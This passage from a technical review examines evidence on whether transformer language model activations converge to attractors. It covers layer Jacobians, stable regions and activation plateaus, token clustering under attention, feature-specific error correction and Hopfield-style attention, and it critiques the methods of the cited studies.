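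The cosine similarity between successive states also rose with depth, but growth in the states' length alone can cause this, as in the vision transformers of the previous section. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how much similarity addition alone produces. If every layer adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosine similarity between the states at layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 is √(ℓ/(ℓ + 1)). This rises from 0.71 between the first two layers to 0.98 between layers 31 and 32.

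Gahtan and colleagues turn this into a baseline for whole models. Their "effective depth" is 1 if all layers have the same representation and equals the number of layers if all the representations are unrelated. The baseline is the effective depth of L layers that add unrelated updates, which is 2L/(L + 1), or about 1.94 for 32 layers. Of the 16 language models they measured, 15 fell below this baseline by roughly 20% to 44%, including Llama 3.1 8B at 24%.

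The states in real layers are therefore more similar than unrelated updates would make them. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the excess similarity to correlated updates, where different layers move the state in similar directions. Correlated updates do not imply convergence either, as the map h → h + v from the first section shows.

The length of the steps between layers is better evidence, and it suggests that the activations don't converge. Steps get shorter as a state approaches a fixed point, but in Llama they stayed about the same length in the early layers and then grew, most steeply in the last third of the model.

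### Ten rotations per unit

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from one reading to the next. The paths circled an average of 10.74 times over the 64 readings, and the researchers say they resemble unstable periodic orbits. When the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, the average was about zero.

A random walk would circle about as often. In this kind of plot, a point moves right while the plotted quantity's rate of change is positive and left while that rate is negative, so any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in the same direction. For 64 values from a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps, their formula gives about 11 rotations on average.

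The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. Recomputing the rates of change after shuffling should still have produced circling paths, so the near-zero average suggests that each value kept its original rate. That breaks the link between values and rates that causes the circling. A random walk would be a better control, and 10.74 rotations are unremarkable compared with one.

### Moving the state to another place

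The claim about attractors rests mainly on a perturbation test. Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions along which Llama's states vary most and laid a grid of about 10 by 10 points over the plane they define. They ran the model on one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the state with one of the grid points and followed the new state's path over the next six layers (12 readings).

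In the paper's results, paths that started at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those that started at layer 0 varied widely and often ended far from the normal path, and those that started at layer 31 did even worse. The abstract, however, places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. In a later conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report a preliminary result that states moved at layers 0 and 7 went back towards their original positions, while those moved at later layers did not. Layer 7 is the only layer at which both versions report recovery.

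Several features of the design make recovery hard to interpret:

- A grid point specifies only two of the state's 4,096 dimensions. The researchers set the rest to their average over all passages and layers, so each replacement also erased most of what the state contained.
- Late states are much longer than early ones and dominate that average. At layer 0, the replacement was probably far longer than a normal state, which could explain the erratic paths.
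- Layer 31 is the last layer, and only one reading follows the replacement there, so the state has almost no time to recover.
- The normal state moves too. Returning to its original position is different from rejoining its path, and the two versions of the paper describe different targets.

A stronger test would use small disturbances and many prompts, and measure the full distance between the disturbed and normal states at each later layer. Dau and colleagues ran a test close to this on the two ordinary transformers they compared with Huginn, and found that small random disturbances grew on average. This is evidence that activations don't generally recover from disturbances, though they may still recover in particular layers or directions.

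### The Jacobians of individual layers

In a follow-up study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also had an untrained version of OLMo, which let them separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which the researchers take as evidence that the layers rotate information. But nearly all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also complex. The expected share is about 98.8% for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent normal entries.

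Their measure of self-alignment is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the directions of the resulting outputs. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in Llama and OLMo. The table gives averages over the early, middle and late layers.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
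| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers rotation-dominated, but their measurements of the Henrici departure suggest something different. This measure compares a matrix's overall size with that of its eigenvalues, and it is zero for a pure rotation. In Llama it was as high as 0.91 in early layers and fell to 0.47 in late ones. Early layers therefore mainly move content from one set of directions into another, like the matrix in the first section with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5).

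The symmetry of the late layers' Jacobians comes largely from the skip connection. A layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a matrix R for what the layer adds. The size of R relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over Llama's depth, and R never became very symmetric. These numbers and the near-perfect symmetry of the untrained model support this explanation, though the paper argues against it. A layer whose Jacobian is close to the identity mostly passes disturbances on unchanged, so it doesn't attract nearby states.

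#### The low-rank bottleneck

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers shows approximately how a small change at the first layer affects the final state. The researchers summarise this product by its effective rank, which is k if the product stretches k directions equally and reduces the rest to zero. The effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama, and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards.

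This is good evidence that training concentrates a model's sensitivity in a few directions. It does not support the paper's further conclusion that only about seven of Llama's directions "survive end-to-end", because effective rank only compares how much different directions stretch. For example, a map that stretches one direction 1,000-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.06, even though it doesn't shrink any direction. A low effective rank therefore doesn't show that disturbances shrink, which an attractor requires.

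The eigenvalues don't show whether activations converge either. Every trained layer had some eigenvalues above 1 in absolute value, and in Llama's middle layers 17% to 30% of them were. Such an eigenvalue would rule out an attractor if a single layer were repeated, but little can be inferred about the product of different layers from their separate eigenvalues. For example, one layer could multiply the first coordinate by 4 and move it to the second, discarding everything else, and the next could multiply the second coordinate by 4 and move it back to the first, again discarding everything else. All the eigenvalues of both layers are zero, but together the layers multiply the first coordinate by 16.

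In an experiment in the same paper, Fernando and Guitchounts kept the eigenvalues of Llama's layers but removed the part of each Jacobian that moves content between directions. The effective rank of the product of the Jacobians rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so most of the bottleneck came from the removed part, which can't be seen in the eigenvalues.

Two features of the method limit all these results. The researchers computed each Jacobian with a single token in the context, which leaves out the influence of other tokens. They also averaged the Jacobians over passages before computing eigenvalues. Averaging can create contraction that none of the individual Jacobians has. For example, a 90-degree rotation to the left and one to the right average to zero, though neither shrinks anything.

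### Related prompts that end up close together

Other researchers compare different prompts instead of following one state. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, including ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions. At every layer, they scaled the states to length 1 and subtracted the average distance within a category from the average distance between categories. This "convergence index" peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With shuffled category labels, it peaked at 0.02 to 0.03.

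The control shows that the models group prompts by meaning, but not that related prompts converge, because the index also rises when the categories move apart. For example, the index rises from 0 to 0.5 if the distance within a category grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while the distance between categories grows from 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers also shuffled the order of the layers, but this can't change the index at any given layer or its peak value. Plotting the two distances separately would show whether prompts in the same category get closer together.

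Another of their measurements counts against settling. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between successive layers was 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle of the network and fell to 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter, so the state changed direction by about 45 to 53 degrees per layer shortly before the output. One caption in the paper attributes a result about ambiguous words to "mock data", which needs correcting before anyone relies on all the paper's figures.

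### Concepts as attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make a stronger claim about the same kind of grouping, suggesting that the layers act as an iterated function system. This is a set of contractions that, applied together repeatedly, bring any starting set of points towards one final set, the attractor. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts about the world of Harry Potter end up close together at layer 24, and so do prompts about Narnia, Star Wars or *The Lord of the Rings*. Programming languages separate best at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

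Their experiments do not test for contraction. They compute a concept's attractor as the average state of its prompts, but any labelled collection of points has such averages. They choose the layer at which different concepts are farthest apart relative to the spread within each one. To connect the averages with an iterated function system, they fit a separate map for each concept so that applying it several times takes the prompts' initial states to their states at the chosen layer. The fitting procedure only allows contractions, so getting one is not evidence that the model itself contracts.

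A good fit is also easy to get, because a linear map on Llama's states has almost 17 million adjustable parameters and the opening example has only seven prompts per fictional world. A fairer test would fit the map on some prompts, use it to predict the states of others, and allow maps that expand.

The choice of layer is a further problem. If layer 19 separates programming languages best, the groups are less distinct by the same measure at every later layer, whereas states that had reached an attractor would stay there.

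Chytas and Singh subtracted the average state of toxic text at layer 16 while a model rewrote toxic sentences. The toxicity score of its output fell from 71.6 to 37.7, slightly below the 39.5 of an earlier steering method that needs paired examples. A measure of overlap with the reference text also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but it need not lead to an attractor. If later layers pulled states back to where they had been, the subtraction would have had little effect. The subtraction may instead have pushed states into another basin. Testing single pushes of gradually increasing size would help distinguish a sudden switch from a smooth change.

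### Tokens that merge under repeated attention

The strongest mathematical results concern the tokens of a single text. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers. Token i has the position x_i and moves according to

dx_i/dt = Σ_j P_ij V x_j.

Here t is depth, P_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and the matrix V determines what information token i takes from token j. Attention depends on the tokens' positions, so as tokens move closer together, they attend to others more similarly.

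In the simplest case, V is the identity and each position is a single number. Suppose three tokens start at −1, 0.5 and 1. The positive tokens attend more and more to the largest one, while the negative token attends to itself. All three move away from zero exponentially, but when their positions are rescaled to remove that growth, the token that started at 0.5 converges to the one that started at 1. The tokens therefore form two clusters, each with a leader that any other tokens in the cluster attend to.

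Geshkovski and colleagues prove a version of this for many dimensions. Once the tokens are rescaled to remove their exponential growth, they converge to the boundary of a convex shape with flat sides, and for almost all starting positions to its corners. The starting positions determine the corners, so the clusters depend on the text. This convergence is only relative, as in the vision transformers of the previous section, because the unscaled tokens never stop moving. If V is minus the identity, all tokens instead collapse to zero under certain conditions.

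The proofs assume one attention head, the same weights at every depth, infinitely many layers, and no feed-forward or normalisation layers. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) keeps every token at length 1, as normalisation roughly does, and describes conditions under which all tokens merge into one cluster. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves a similar result for models in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in Llama, but in simulations the tokens usually formed several clusters that lasted for a very long time. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) treats these long-lived clusters as a central feature of such systems. In a model with 32 layers, they would matter more than the eventual merging into one cluster, although they are slowly changing states and not attractors.

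The assumptions that every layer has the same weights and that there are no feed-forward layers remain especially unrealistic for language models. When the weights differ, each layer may pull tokens towards different clusters. Feed-forward layers can also undo clustering, because although they can't separate two identical vectors, they can amplify a small difference between similar ones. Training encourages this, since a language model must predict a different next token at almost every position, and a complete merger would make all its predictions the same. ALBERT, an older language model, uses the same weights in every layer but has feed-forward layers. Running it beyond its usual depth and measuring the distances between tokens would show whether those feed-forward layers are enough to prevent clustering.

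## Stable regions and error correction in language models

A language model's output can be robust to a disturbance even if its internal states never converge. In many models, changing a state in an early layer has little effect on the output until the change is fairly large, and then the output changes abruptly. Researchers call the regions where the output barely changes stable regions or activation plateaus, and some regard them as basins of attraction.

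### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of two prompts, just after the first layer. They then moved in a straight line from one state, A, to the other, B:

A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1.

They put 50 of these states back into the model one at a time, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final state had moved from its value at α = 0.

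One pair of prompts differed only in their endings, "was very" and "was in". The final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts ended with the more similar phrases "cloud of mist" and "cloud of dust", the final state changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar ones in the same region.

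The second conclusion is less secure because the researchers divided each curve by its total change, so a steady rise looks the same whether that change is tiny or large. Untrained networks also produce nearly straight curves, which the researchers interpret as a lack of stable regions. Comparing absolute distances would show whether the total change was tiny or large.

They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models. In OLMo they became steeper during training, and the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Plots of planes through three states in the larger OLMo model showed smooth gradients before training, then separate regions whose borders sharpened as training progressed. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama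 models, but not in Gemma.

The stable regions seem to be large. The path between two unrelated prompts usually crossed one visible boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in a single feed-forward layer changed sign.

### Saturation and normalisation

Converting scores to probabilities can create plateaus by itself. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the difference between their scores falls in a straight line from 10 to −10. The first token's probability stays above 99% for the first 27% of the path and below 1% for the last 27%. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) saw this effect in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The KL divergence between the original and disturbed predictions rose in a step even when they disturbed the final layer's output, which no later layer could correct. This effect can't explain the results of Janiak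 and colleagues, because they measured the state before it was converted to probabilities.

Normalisation is another possible cause. Along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the vectors are shorter in the middle, and their direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends. Rescaling them therefore produces a mild S-shaped curve. However, untrained models also rescale their states, and their curves are nearly straight.

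Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested this more directly in *Activation plateaus* and found almost identical plateaus in GPT-2 Large and in a version whose normalisation had been replaced by a linear operation. Plateaus therefore don't require an explicit normalisation step, although the modified model started from an ordinary GPT-2, so its other parts may have learned to do the same job.

### Real and synthetic states

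Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an *Interim research report* on GPT-2 Small, rotated states in random directions. When the states came from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. This difference suggests that the plateaus are related to the states the model has learned to use, since they don't surround every possible state.

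A random rotation, like the random noise in the Huginn test, barely moves the state along any one direction, so a small response can occur without error correction. However, this applies equally to synthetic states, so it doesn't explain the difference between synthetic and real states.

Giglemiani and colleagues made more realistic synthetic states using a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They disturbed 1,000 states of each kind and recorded how large the disturbance had to be before the final state moved 20 units:

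- Real states tolerated the largest disturbances.
- Random states with the same mean and covariance as real ones tolerated less.
- Synthetic states that matched both how often the dictionary directions occur and the angles between them did about as well as the random states.
- Synthetic states that matched only the frequencies did worst.

The paper says in one place that synthetic states lack plateaus, but its measurements show a difference of degree.

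Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a sharper distinction between real and synthetic states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They moved along a circle through two states and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Two real states usually lay in separate regions of slow change with a barrier of fast change between them, while two synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared a single slow region. The barrier was higher for a real pair than for a synthetic pair about 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

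Slow regions therefore also contain unrealistic states, and the barriers between real states distinguish them from unrealistic ones. This fits the idea that a model learns to separate its training inputs.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that models correct synthetic states. Real states usually grow a little longer at each layer, while the synthetic ones shrink at many layers. After more layers, the synthetic states begin to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. But very different states can grow at the same rate. Measuring the distance from each synthetic state to the nearest real ones would show whether it moves towards them.

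### Flat output without convergence

Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus gradually became flatter, and their boundaries sharper, as more layers separated the disturbance from the measurement. The feed-forward layers' Jacobians were largest near the boundary, and their effects roughly multiply from layer to layer.

Attractors could produce this pattern. Applying tanh(2x) five times takes 0.1 to 0.936 and 0.5 to 0.957, so nearly all positive starting values end up close together. But applying tanh(20x) just once takes 0.1 to 0.964 and 0.5 to almost exactly 1. The output is about as flat, even though there was no iteration through which a state could converge.

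A curve can also look flat even if no disturbance shrinks. Suppose the layers leave small disturbances the same size but push states on opposite sides of a boundary 20 times further apart. Movement within each region then looks negligible relative to the total change. Finlayson and colleagues' regions are likewise slow only compared with their surroundings. Plateaus could therefore be consistent with Dau and colleagues' finding that small random disturbances grew on average in two ordinary transformers.

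Giglemiani and colleagues found that GPT-2's plateaus have a slope. Even small disturbances move the final state in proportion to their size, so different states on a plateau lead to different final states. Later layers shrink the disturbance only if this slope is below 1. Even then, the states don't meet by the last layer.

The regions have some connection to behaviour. In Llama, Finlayson and colleagues found separate slow regions for English, Chinese and Greek text. As they moved a state from the English region into the Chinese one, the model's top prediction switched to Chinese. They then added a vector pointing from English to Chinese, choosing its length for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the Chinese region. On general web text, this lowered the share of non-Chinese top predictions to 6.6%, compared with 8.2% for the fixed length that had worked best on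 Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the improvement over that fixed length was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. Using the regions to choose the length therefore helps, but most of the effect comes from adding the vector.

### Feature-specific error correction

The theory of superposition led researchers to look for plateaus. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then slightly activates others. A network that computes with these features must suppress the small errors but still respond to genuine features, so it should respond more to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally large disturbance spread over several.

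In an early test, Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards another real state than towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later judged this comparison flawed because the directions were made by subtracting the original state. Heimersheim now has less confidence in the earlier result.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used better controls in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the last token's state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing the state's length, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They tested pairs of directions and mixtures of each pair, taking the median response over 30 short texts. For each mixture, they found the smallest rotation that pushed the response past a threshold, set at half the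 largest response that the less effective direction in the pair could produce alone.

Let u and v be the parts of that rotation along the two directions, and let u₁ and v₁ be the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(u/u₁)^p + (v/v₁)^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture works as well as either direction alone, after allowing for differences in sensitivity. If p is above 2, mixtures work less well, as the theory predicts for features. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

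| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

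The differences between randomly paired states are the best control, because they have similar statistics to the matched differences but no shared concept. The MELBO result is weaker evidence, because its interval nearly reaches 2 and searching for large effects may favour directions that happen to work better than their neighbours.

The matched differences also had a mean p above 2 in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Across all the models and variations in method, the mean ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned these directions into random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

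The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs about 5% more rotation (measured by the sine of the angle) than either direction alone. If the model responded to each feature entirely separately, the mixture would need 41% more.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the effect would be larger with the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so this is better evidence that inexact features understate the effect than of how much they understate it.

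A value of p above 2 shows that the model treats some directions differently, but not why. The researchers acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a tendency to move unusual states back towards usual ones, without any correction specific to features. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Because the threshold is half the maximum response, p describes the shape of a region's boundary, not whether states inside it converge.

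### Attention as memory retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, gave another reason to expect attractors in transformers. They designed a Hopfield network with continuous values and the update

ξ → X softmax(βXᵀξ).

Here ξ is the state and the columns of X are the stored patterns. The softmax turns the similarity between the state and each pattern into weights that add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the patterns. The number β controls how strongly the most similar patterns dominate.

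If the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, this update equals tanh(βξ). With β = 2, it is the example from the first section, whose two attractors lie close to the two patterns. With β = 0.5, the only attractor is the patterns' average, 0. More generally, a group of similar patterns can share an attractor near their average. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that if a pattern is well separated from the others, a single update from a nearby state comes very close to that pattern's attractor.

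Attention does much the same calculation. A token's query, which encodes what information to retrieve, corresponds to the state, and the keys of the tokens it attends to correspond to the stored patterns. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) notes that the match is exact only if each token's value equals its key, which is not generally true in transformers. When they differ, attention still retrieves information by similarity, but applying the same update to its output would not necessarily move it closer to an attractor.

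A transformer also uses different weights for each update. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) therefore treats each part of a layer as a single step that lowers an energy function, without requiring that step to reach a fixed point. A single step can even be more useful than the endpoint. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) describes a simplified form of attention in which one step brings a noisy vector into the space spanned by the stored patterns, but repeated steps would shrink it to zero.

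The attention patterns in BERT, an older language model, look more like averaging than the recall of single memories. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention. For many heads in the early layers, the count was typically more than half of all the tokens. For most heads in the last layers, it was between 1/32 and 1/8, or 17 to 64 tokens in a text of 512.

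The large size of stable regions is poor evidence for the Hopfield account. The patterns that attention retrieves from are the tokens of the current text, so its attractors would change from text to text, and each head would have its own. The regions that Janiak and colleagues found are in the residual stream and reflect the combined effect of many layers.

Two experiments suggest that attention doesn't create the regions. Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the attention outputs in GPT-2 Large with their averages along the path between two prompts, and the plateaus hardly changed. When they did the same to the feed-forward outputs, the plateaus disappeared. Finlayson and colleagues still found separate English and Chinese regions after removing all the earlier text except a start-of-text marker, which left almost nothing for attention to retrieve.

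The feed-forward layers could act as a memory, with patterns stored in their weights. Ramsauer and colleagues propose a Hopfield layer of this kind as a replacement for a standard feed-forward layer. But standard feed-forward layers don't use a softmax over stored patterns, so the proofs of convergence don't apply to them.
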